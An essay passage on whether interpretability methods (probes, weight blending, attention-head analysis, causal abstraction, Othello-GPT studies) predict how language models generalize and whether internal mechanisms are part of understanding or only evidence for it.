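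High scores show that language models can solve such problems, but they are much weaker evidence about how the models do it. A model could succeed at a game by forming a hypothesis about the rules and testing it, by trying moves until something works, or by recognizing a variation on a game from its training. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the sceptics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus warn against confusing high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

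Records of play would help narrow down how a player succeeds. A player who relies on trial and error should need many more moves than one who has worked out the rules, and what they learn on one level should help little on the next if it combines the same rules in a new way. A player who relies on recognizing old games should do much worse when a game includes a rule that no earlier game contained. A total score doesn't show these differences, since two models could both get 60% but fail on quite different games.

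## Does looking inside a model predict how it will generalize?

If two models get the same score but would fail on different questions, an examiner wants to know which failures to expect. Some defenders of mechanism-based criteria think inspection can show this, because a mechanism is evidence of robust generalization whether or not it is part of what understanding is. If this evidential reply is right, internal evidence should predict which of several systems that behave alike on familiar cases will succeed on new ones, and experiments can test whether it does. For example, someone who could look into Karl's and Ruth's heads after they handed in identical exam papers should be able to say which of them will cope with a 25 kg child.

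The claim has practical value only if looking inside a model predicts generalization better than easier methods do. An examiner could also ask the students how confident they are, find out how they studied, or just give them the question about the 25 kg child.

### A hundred copies of one model

Models that score about the same on a familiar test can differ greatly on a new one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same weights except in a small final part, and saw the same examples in different orders. On new sentences of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average.

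The researchers then used a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", even though both use the same words. The copies scored between 0.0% and 66.2% on pairs like this, where the subject and object swap places, and between 4% and 76% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

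But the hundred copies do not divide neatly into Karls and Ruths, because all of them relied on a shortcut, some more strongly than others. Guessing would have scored 50% on the swapped sentences. The best copy did only a little better, and the average was 19%. None of the copies could handle the passive. They correctly labeled "The authors were supported by the tourists" as implying "The tourists supported the authors", but they nearly always wrongly labeled "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers" too.

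McCoy and colleagues found all this without looking inside any of the copies. But they had to suspect the shortcut first, or they would have had no reason to write those sentences.

### Sorting the copies by their weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same hundred copies and tried to sort them using only familiar sentences. Their method was to blend two copies by averaging their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the lists of weights in copies A and B, a blend is

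θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. Some pairs of copies produced blends that worked about as well as the originals. For other pairs, the blends in the middle made more errors, as if someone had mixed the steps of two different recipes. Juneja and colleagues grouped together the copies that blended well, and got one large cluster and one cluster of twelve.

The two clusters behaved differently on the new test. Where shared words pointed to the wrong answer, the large cluster averaged 30% and the small one 10%, with none of the small cluster's twelve copies scoring above about 16%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a similar division between copies when researchers join layers of one to layers of another.

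This is some support for the evidential reply, but the two clusters also differed slightly on the familiar test, where the large cluster averaged 84.4% and the small one 83.9%. Scores within each cluster varied by less than that gap, so the familiar scores alone would have separated many of the copies. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the clusters track scores on the new test more closely, and that they differ in sensitivity to grammar rather than overall quality.

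That reply raises another difficulty, because the large cluster also relied on a shortcut. Its members tended to treat any complete clause in a sentence as true, so they inferred "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Copies in the small cluster, which relied less on grammar, were more likely to avoid this mistake. Knowing a copy's cluster therefore helps predict which mistakes it will make, but does not show that it understands sentences better in general.

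The blending method also doesn't identify any mechanism. It shows that two copies differ but not how, and someone who had only the clusters would still have to test a member of each on new sentences to learn how that cluster generalizes. The method doesn't work for every model either. The researchers found no clear clusters among copies of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer. RoBERTa also did better than BERT on the new test.

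### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a more direct test of the evidential reply. They trained 270 small transformers to say whether a string of brackets is valid. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. There are two rules a model could learn:

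- **Counting:** the string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- **Nesting:** the string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and, in addition, *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*.

The string (()) passes both rules. The string )( passes only the counting rule, because it closes a bracket before opening one. Every string in the training data passed both rules or failed both, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

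The researchers then gave the models 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six models accepted all of them, so they were counting. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Many of the others fell in between.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position in a text contributes to the next step. They used only familiar strings to search for heads that separated positions where a string had closed too many brackets from positions where it had not. A model that only counts has no obvious use for this distinction.

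Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new strings. Nearly all two-layer models tended not to count, so some of these results could have been predicted without looking inside. But the researchers report that the heads improved the predictions even when they accounted for each model's design and training settings.

The absence of a head was much less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no detectable head. A test that required the head would have failed these models even though they passed the behavioural test, which is the kind of mistake the chauvinism objection warns about. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because a network can check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly.

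### A sign that is not a cause

The researchers also tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions, which erased the pattern, and tested the model on the new strings again. The result depended on the kind of head. Some heads always attended most to positions with too many closing brackets, and models with these heads became worse at nesting, as one would expect. Other heads attended to those positions only if the whole string ended with too many closing brackets, and models with these heads became better at nesting. Heads of this second kind were a good sign that a model followed the nesting rule, even though they made the model follow it less well.

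Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where people with red hair respond differently to painkillers, though nobody thinks the hair is the cause. They suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may work on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

This is a serious problem for anyone who makes a particular mechanism a requirement for understanding, because understanding should not require a structure that makes a system worse at the task. Mechanisms can still serve as evidence, since a structure can be a good indicator without contributing to performance.

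It also makes ablation (switching off part of a network) look less reliable when researchers try it only on familiar data. Erasing these models' attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect poorly predicted the effect on new strings. A researcher who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the same problem in other settings, where removing a circuit may suppress a behaviour throughout a test set even though the circuit is unreliable when the inputs change.

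In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. A model could learn to move the first "does" or "do" to the front, or to move the one in the main clause, which is the grammatical rule. In the training data, both rules always picked the same word. Having an attention head that attended to the main verb's "does" again predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule, though less precisely. Of the models with the head, 76% followed the rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head. Erasing the head's attention pattern left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

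These results depend on conditions that are rare outside the laboratory. The researchers knew both rules in advance and could look for a correlation across hundreds of similar models. A company that has trained one large language model doesn't have hundreds of similar ones to compare.

### Which answers will be right?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and used five tasks: working out which person in a sentence the next word should name, judging whether an item's price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and following an instruction.

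They compared three sources of evidence:

1. **Confidence.** The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer.
2. **Ordinary probes.** A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a network's internal activity, in this case whether the answer will be right. Researchers choose where to look without knowing whether the model uses the activity there.
3. **Causal variables.** Activity that earlier experiments had shown the model uses to reach its answer.

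The difference between the last two matters because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word.

The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, transplants activity from one question to another. Suppose the model answers price questions by first working out some intermediate result *V*, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Given a new question, the researchers copy the activity that carries *V* and insert it while the model is answering other questions, ones it is known to get right. If *V* is doing its job, the model's answers should change in the way that the inserted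 value of *V* requires. If the answers change unpredictably, the model has probably not computed *V* properly for the new question, and its answer is suspect. Formally, the method estimates the probability of the answer *Y* given *V* by averaging over everything else in the model's activity, the background *B*:

P(*Y* | *V*) = E_B[P(*Y* | *V*, *B*)].

Huang and colleagues made the questions unfamiliar by changing details that should not matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each task, the table shows one change and the best result from each source of evidence that does not use causal variables.

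| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

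Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no general advantage on familiar questions. For prices, an ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, and for MMLU the model's confidence did slightly better than either. Knowledge of the mechanism was most useful on unfamiliar questions, which is consistent with the evidential reply.

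The method's advantage was also largest where researchers knew most about the mechanism. They had a detailed account of how the model handles names and prices. For MMLU, which ranges from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only part of how the model selects one of several options, and the method beat confidence by just 0.04.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. This seems to conflict with the bracket experiments because the two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues wanted to know which rule a whole model had learned, and a side effect of learning the rule can reveal that. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual process had produced one particular answer. A side effect is much less useful for this, since it may be present whether or not the process has worked.

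For the same reason, their results do not directly confirm the evidential reply, which is about choosing between systems that behave alike. A correct answer is also not always a sign of understanding. The researchers describe the correct procedure in the recall task as itself a lookup table, so the method can predict that the model will recall a fact without showing that the model understands anything. The method also requires someone to have already worked out the mechanism, and nobody has done this for most of what language models do.

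### Olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a contest that comes closer to the choice a user of language models has to make. Entrants consider a model that has solved a difficult mathematics problem and predict whether it would still succeed on most variants of the problem. In one problem, the solver is given a triangle's side lengths and must find the length of a certain segment. The organizers have written the solution as a short program, so they can change the side lengths as often as they like and calculate each new answer.

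The contest has 180 problems, half of them never published on the internet, and at least eight models. The organizers tested two simple methods of predicting whether a capable model's solution to a problem was robust, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe of the model's internal activity did little better than guessing, at 58%, while a method based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time. These figures are uncertain by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, and entrants should be able to improve on both methods.

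*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability. The evidential reply has good support in small networks and in tasks whose mechanism researchers already know, but it is so far mostly unproven on the hard problems where people most want to know whether a model understands.

### Good mechanisms beside bad ones

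Inspection is harder in large models partly because they contain a mix of good and shallow mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz think this mix significantly affects how far we can trust the models.

When Ruth solves a few lever problems, we expect her to solve the next one because we assume the same grasp of levers will produce her answer. If several mechanisms can produce a model's answers, we can't assume this, because a bad mechanism may produce the next answer even if a good one produced those we have seen. Researchers who find the good mechanism inside the model have not shown that it will still produce the answers when the questions change.

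Suppose a model has a sound procedure for answering questions about levers and also a shortcut. On familiar questions, the sound procedure supplies 90% of the answers and the shortcut 10%, and both are always right. On a new kind of question, the sound procedure is still always right but supplies only 40% of the answers. The shortcut supplies the other 60% and is right half the time, so the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. An inspector could correctly report that the model has a sound procedure, but anyone who relied on that report to predict the model's accuracy on the new questions would greatly overestimate it.

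Some of the bracket models behaved much like this. Eighteen of the smallest ones were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they called a new string valid if and only if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. None of the small models trained with a penalty on large weights behaved this way.

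Inspectors therefore have to look for bad mechanisms as well as good ones. They can show that a sound procedure exists by finding it, but to show that nothing else will take over, they would need a nearly complete account of the model. In terms of the earlier calculation about levers, if a structure is eight times more likely in a model that understands, finding it provides less than a factor of eight in evidence about questions where other mechanisms might take over.

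People also use a mixture of mechanisms. Someone who understands levers may still answer from habit when tired, and we don't stop trusting them because of it. Several mechanisms can also make a system more reliable, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The important question is which mechanism determines the answer when they disagree. To find out, an examiner can write questions on which the suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. McCoy and colleagues did this with swapped sentences, and Li and colleagues did it with unnested brackets.

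### Would more questions do as well?

Once an examiner has thought of such a question, they often have little need to look inside the model. Ten strings like `)(` can distinguish a model that always follows the nesting rule from one that always counts brackets. A model that guessed at random would reject all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, on average.

Behavioural tests also usually require fewer resources. Juneja and colleagues needed 114 hours on graphics processors to compare their hundred copies. Testing nine blends of each of the 4,950 pairs of copies on 512 sentences means judging about 23 million sentences. Giving every copy a new test with 10,000 questions would require one million answers. Counterfactual simulation is also demanding, because the model has to run again for every transplant and researchers must find the mechanism beforehand.

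Small changes to existing questions can reveal weaknesses in a model. Millière and Buckner describe how Kosinski (2023) found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs. Without examining the model's weights, Ullman (2023) then found that it did much worse when he made minor changes to the stories that preserved the need to reason about false beliefs.

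Researchers also need behavioural evidence to interpret internal evidence. They know that a certain attention head is a sign of nesting only because they tested models with and without the head on new strings. Without those tests, they could have guessed that the head was a reliable sign, but they could not have known how reliable it was.

Behavioural testing has two weaknesses that inspection might help with. First, rare failures take many questions to find. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 questions, an examiner needs about 30,000 consecutive questions without a failure, and they have to be typical of the questions people will actually ask. Second, examiners can't test for a shortcut they haven't thought of. It took some ingenuity to suspect that a model might be judging sentences by their shared words, and larger models may have shortcuts that no person would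 think of.

Looking inside a model can suggest which inputs to test. For example, a network that adds numbers by averaging points on a single circle should fail when the points are nearly opposite, and someone who knew the mechanism could predict those errors before seeing any. Li and colleagues mention a similar case in a language model, where Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the attention patterns the model used in a counting task, worked out what kind of input ought to mislead it, and constructed a "visual illusion" that did. *Position* (2026) proposes a general standard that an account of a real mechanism should predict what the model does when researchers change the inputs so that the mechanism still works but the shortcuts fail.

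Used in this way, inspection and behavioural testing complement each other. A researcher looks inside the model to decide which questions to ask, and the model's answers show whether she read its mechanism correctly. How much inspection adds depends on how often it leads to a question that a thoughtful examiner would have missed, and nobody has measured this for large models. Štefánik and colleagues admit they are assuming that a model's ordinary behaviour on a problem will usually provide too little evidence. Their contest allows entrants to use behaviour as well as internal activity, so its results could show that the assumption is wrong.

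## Can inspection tell which mechanism a model uses?

Inspection can guide an examiner only if it identifies the mechanism correctly. Someone who looked inside Karl's and Ruth's heads for the law of the lever might miss Ruth's rule because it took an unfamiliar form, or might read the rule into Karl's list of answers by interpreting the list too generously. Studies of neural networks provide examples of both errors.

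### Finding a board in Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, the small network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training included no description of a board. After training on 20 million randomly played games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well, at 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

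In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A person would check a move by looking at the board, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had something similar. They trained probes on the network's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty.

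A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A non-linear probe has an extra layer of units, which lets it respond to combinations of numbers. The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. The non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong.

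The non-linear probe's result depended on something that training had added to the network, since the same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on the untrained network. Without this comparison, the result could have been misleading, because the network's activity carries information about the moves so far, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from those moves even if the network did not.

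The researchers then tested whether the network used this board. They changed its activity until the probe indicated a different position, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and let the network continue its computation. If it used the board, it should now predict the moves legal in the new position. Counting every wrong or missing move as an error, they found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

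### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network using linear probes with different labels. These probes classified each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours", and were correct for up to 99.6% of squares.

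A little algebra shows how one question can be so much harder than the other. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. If the activity contains *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe for colour can use only a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

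- **Black discs:** *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, so *c* must be positive.
- **White discs:** *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, so *c* must be negative.

No weights meet all four conditions. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply *m* by *t*, so it can find the colours.

The new description also made editing easier. Li and colleagues had needed repeated small adjustments to change a disc, but Nanda and colleagues only had to add a vector in the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Their edits produced 0.10 errors per position when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

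### Is linearity a fact about the network or about our tools?

When a network encodes information linearly, that is evidence that the network can easily use it. Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step. A linear probe is too simple to do much computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to extract the information.

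But neither point makes linearity a requirement. Before Nanda and colleagues, a researcher who insisted on a linear representation would have concluded that Othello-GPT did not represent the board, even though the edits had already shown that it did and that it used the representation. She would have been wrong because she had tested whether each piece was black or white, rather than whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent.

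We can call it methodological chauvinism when a researcher discounts a model's solution because she can't read it with her instruments. This differs from the mechanistic chauvinism described by Millière and Rathkopf, which is discounting a solution because people solve the problem differently. Methodological chauvinism is easier to overlook, since the researcher may have no view about how a mind should work.

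Whether a representation counts as linear can also depend on how we describe what it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects, which depends on the square of the distance between them. If one unit's activity equals the squared distance, the unit represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly. The second description fits the physics better, even though people normally think in terms of distance.

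Some networks seem to use formats that no such redescription makes linear. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues know of no large language model in which researchers have shown that a non-linear representation plays a causal role. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the studies they list assumed linearity.

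### One small network, thousands of explanations

Researchers could avoid this chauvinism by allowing any format, but they would risk finding mechanisms everywhere. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations even for a tiny network. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

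A model can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues used two strategies to test whether only one method would meet the usual standards of interpretability research.

First, they looked for circuits by removing parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 remainders that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each unit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

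Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each step might occur. To test a match, they copied the activity for a step from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

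These numbers overstate the problem for a criterion of understanding. Many of the explanations disagree only about where a step takes place, which makes no difference to whether a system understands. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from slight random noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear.

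### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result. Researchers who look for an algorithm in a network often recode a layer's activity before testing it, because the information about one step of the algorithm is usually spread over many units. They apply a reversible map φ to the activity **x** and treat part of φ(**x**) as the algorithm's intermediate result. If φ can only be a rotation, the method assumes that the information is encoded linearly. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function.

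Their answer was that a perfect match then exists between a network and *any* algorithm that gives the same answers, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
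5. The network gives the right answers.

We can see why by trying to match Karl to Ruth's rule. Karl has a separate memory for each question on last year's exam. We write a list that pairs each memory with the product Ruth would calculate, so his memory of the seesaw question goes with 30 × 2 = 60. Every step of Ruth's reasoning now has a counterpart in Karl's head. If we swap one product for another, we can use the list to find the state of Karl's that leads to the answer Ruth would then give. The match is perfect on last year's exam, but we did the multiplying when we wrote the list. Sutter and colleagues likewise describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

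In practice, researchers have to learn φ from examples. The proof doesn't guarantee that they can, but Sutter and colleagues often did. One task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to …". Their algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then chooses the other. Using a flexible φ, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models that could not do the task.

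They also followed a model with 410 million weights through its training. The model began to answer correctly after about 3,000 steps, but their most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the beginning. A linear map did so only near the end, and its match improved roughly as the model's answers did.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss mechanisms in other formats, but if they allow every map, they learn almost nothing about a network by finding an algorithm in it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principle for deciding how much complexity to allow between these extremes.

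### Does a rock run a program?

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam, whose earlier work introduced the chauvinism objection, argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine defined by a table of states, like Block's Coke machine). John Searle made a related argument in 1992. If they are right, it means nothing to say that a brain or a computer runs one program rather than another.

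Suppose someone puts four nickels into the Coke machine, one after another. The machine is in state 1 just before the first and third coins, and in state 2 just before the second and fourth. Over the same period, a rock passes through four physical states, A, B, C and D, which all differ because its molecules keep moving. If we call A and C "state 1" and B and D "state 2", the rock has gone through the same states as the machine.

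The standard reply is that a system must also do the right thing in circumstances that don't arise. If the second coin had been a dime, the machine would have produced a Coke and a nickel in change, but nothing we could do to the rock corresponds to inserting a dime. David Chalmers added that a program's states should have separate components, each realized by a different part of the system, and that these parts should affect one another as the program specifies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that relabelling a wall's states afterwards does not make the wall produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

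Geiger and colleagues point out that the matches in Sutter's proof satisfy causal constraints like these. The recoded activity has separate parts, and changing one of them has exactly the effect the algorithm requires. They regard the proof as a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

The proof applies only to networks that already give the right answers, so it does not revive the objection that a rock could count as understanding levers. But it undermines the standard reply where a criterion of understanding most needs it, which is in distinguishing Karl from Ruth when both give the right answers. Causal constraints alone do not do this if we may recode their inner states however we like.

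Geiger and colleagues show by example how recoding can create a step that a circuit seems to lack. A child sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs match or neither does. The obvious method is to check each pair and compare the results. A circuit could instead check the first pair and work out the final answer directly from all four pictures, with no part recording whether the second pair matches. But that fact follows from the other two results. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A flexible map can therefore treat the two results together as a hidden record of the second pair, and certain changes to the circuit's wiring have the same effect as changing that record.

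The same question arises for disc colours in Othello-GPT. We can work out that a disc is black if it is mine and it is Black's turn, but that doesn't show that the network ever does. Editing doesn't settle this either, because on any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes whether it is mine or yours.

### Ruling out bad matches

The obvious remedy is to limit how complicated a match can be. Researchers who used probes had earlier proposed checking how easily a probe could memorize arbitrary labels, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never resolved. A simplicity rule also leaves ties, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a quite different explanation because it uses one more unit. A limit that is too strict becomes another chauvinism of method.

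It is safer to treat simplicity as a matter of degree and to compare networks. In Sutter's experiments, a very flexible map could match the algorithm to the untrained model, but much simpler maps could match it to the model only after enough training. The perfect match with the untrained model shows how much a flexible map can contribute by itself. When a simpler map succeeds only after training, the rest of the match must come from the trained model.

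Researchers can also test a match on new cases. Sutter and colleagues learned a map from sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names, much as the list for Karl would fail on a question about a 25 kg child. An ordinary test set did not reveal this failure because its new sentences used familiar names. The edits to Othello-GPT passed a harder test by working on positions that cannot occur in a real game.

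Geiger and colleagues think generalization is the right standard for deciding which matches explain a system's behaviour. For example, if a child really compares two pairs, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the match is contrived, but such a match doesn't help predict what the network will do next. The maps used to successfully predict a language model's correct answers from its causal variables were all linear, which is some reason to think they follow the model's own workings.

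A third check is whether different methods agree. For Othello-GPT, the probes and the edits both indicate that the network represents the board. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn, which makes sense if the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours". From the network's weights, they worked out what its first layer records when a move is played, and this was nearly opposite to their probe's direction for "empty". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model with a new method and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

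Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Nanda and colleagues took the directions for their edits from their probes, so a mistake in the probes could have affected both the probe results and the edit results. The alternating pattern in the attention heads is more independent evidence, because the researchers could see it without a probe.

### How confident can we be?

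We can be very confident that Othello-GPT tracks the discs and uses this information to predict moves, because the results on unreachable positions would be hard to explain otherwise. We can be fairly confident that "mine" and "yours" describe its workings better than "black" and "white", since they allow simpler probes and fit the attention heads.

We know much less about how the network gets from the moves to the board, or from the board to its predictions. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board, which suggests that it has another way to find them. Yet editing its representation of the board late in the game still changes its predictions, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits are at work, in which case there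 would be no single mechanism to find.

Confidence therefore falls as the description becomes more detailed. This is a problem for a criterion that requires one particular algorithm, as the dispute over whether networks add by rotating or averaging already suggested. It is less of a problem for a criterion that requires only that something inside the system connects its cases, because the result would be the same under many rival explanations. When the results differ, as they do for "Karl has a list" and "Karl has a rule", the explanations usually also predict different behaviour on some new question, which the examiner can ask.

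This confidence should be lower for large language models. Researchers knew the rules of Othello, could calculate the correct board for any game, and could train probes on millions of positions. Nobody has a comparable correct answer for what a model should represent when it discusses the causes of a war. Researchers have to guess which concepts to look for, and even in Othello the natural guess, that the model represents pieces as black or white, was wrong.

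## Are mechanisms part of understanding or only evidence of it?

Even an examiner who could always tell which mechanism produced an answer would have to decide whether a missing mechanism means that the system does not understand, or only that it is less likely to. Philosophers and computer scientists take roughly four positions on this, and an invented case shows where they disagree.

### Two machines that always agree

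Beam and Quilt are computers that have learned to answer typed questions about levers. In their seesaw questions, the two children's weights and the first child's distance from the pivot can each be any whole number from 1 to 100, which gives a million questions. Beam answers all of them with one rule, multiplying the first child's weight by her distance and dividing by the second child's weight.

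Quilt has a separate rule for every pair of weights. One rule applies only when the first child weighs 30 kg and the second 20 kg, and it multiplies the distance by 1.5. Another applies only when the children weigh 30 kg and 25 kg, and it multiplies the distance by 1.2. Quilt has 10,000 of these rules, each covering 100 questions, and nothing in it connects one rule with another.

Both machines can answer questions about crowbars, explain why it helps to move the lighter child outwards, and predict what would happen if someone moved the pivot. Beam applies the same principle each time, while Quilt uses additional special rules. They give the same answer to every possible question, word for word. If someone asks how they arrived at 3 metres, both reply that they multiplied weight by distance, which is true only of Beam.

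Block's conversation machine stored a separate reply for every conversation. Quilt is less extreme, since each of its rules works for many questions, including some that never came up in training.

### Understanding as an ability

On an account like Alison Hills's, a person who understands something can draw her own inferences about it. If understanding consists entirely of such abilities, a mechanism matters only as evidence that someone has them, and Quilt understands levers exactly as well as Beam does.

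Daniel Dennett's view of belief leads to a similar verdict. He recommended taking the "intentional stance" towards a system, which means predicting what it will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) classes him as an interpretationist, someone who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour. On this view, what happens inside the system is not directly relevant. Beam and Quilt behave identically, so any beliefs about levers that explain one's behaviour also explain the other's.

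*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines the idea mathematically. It appeals to pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which a concept's meaning comes only from its observable consequences. To understand a subject, a system must score well on average across all the questions in it (for example, above 0.7) and almost never give a ridiculous answer (for example, less than once in 1,000 questions). Beam and Quilt both meet these conditions.

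A good argument for this position comes from imagining Quilt's organization in a person. Suppose a neuroscientist scans an engineer who has designed cranes for thirty years and finds thousands of unconnected special rules in her brain. Most people would conclude that her brain understands levers in a surprising way, rather than that she had never understood them.

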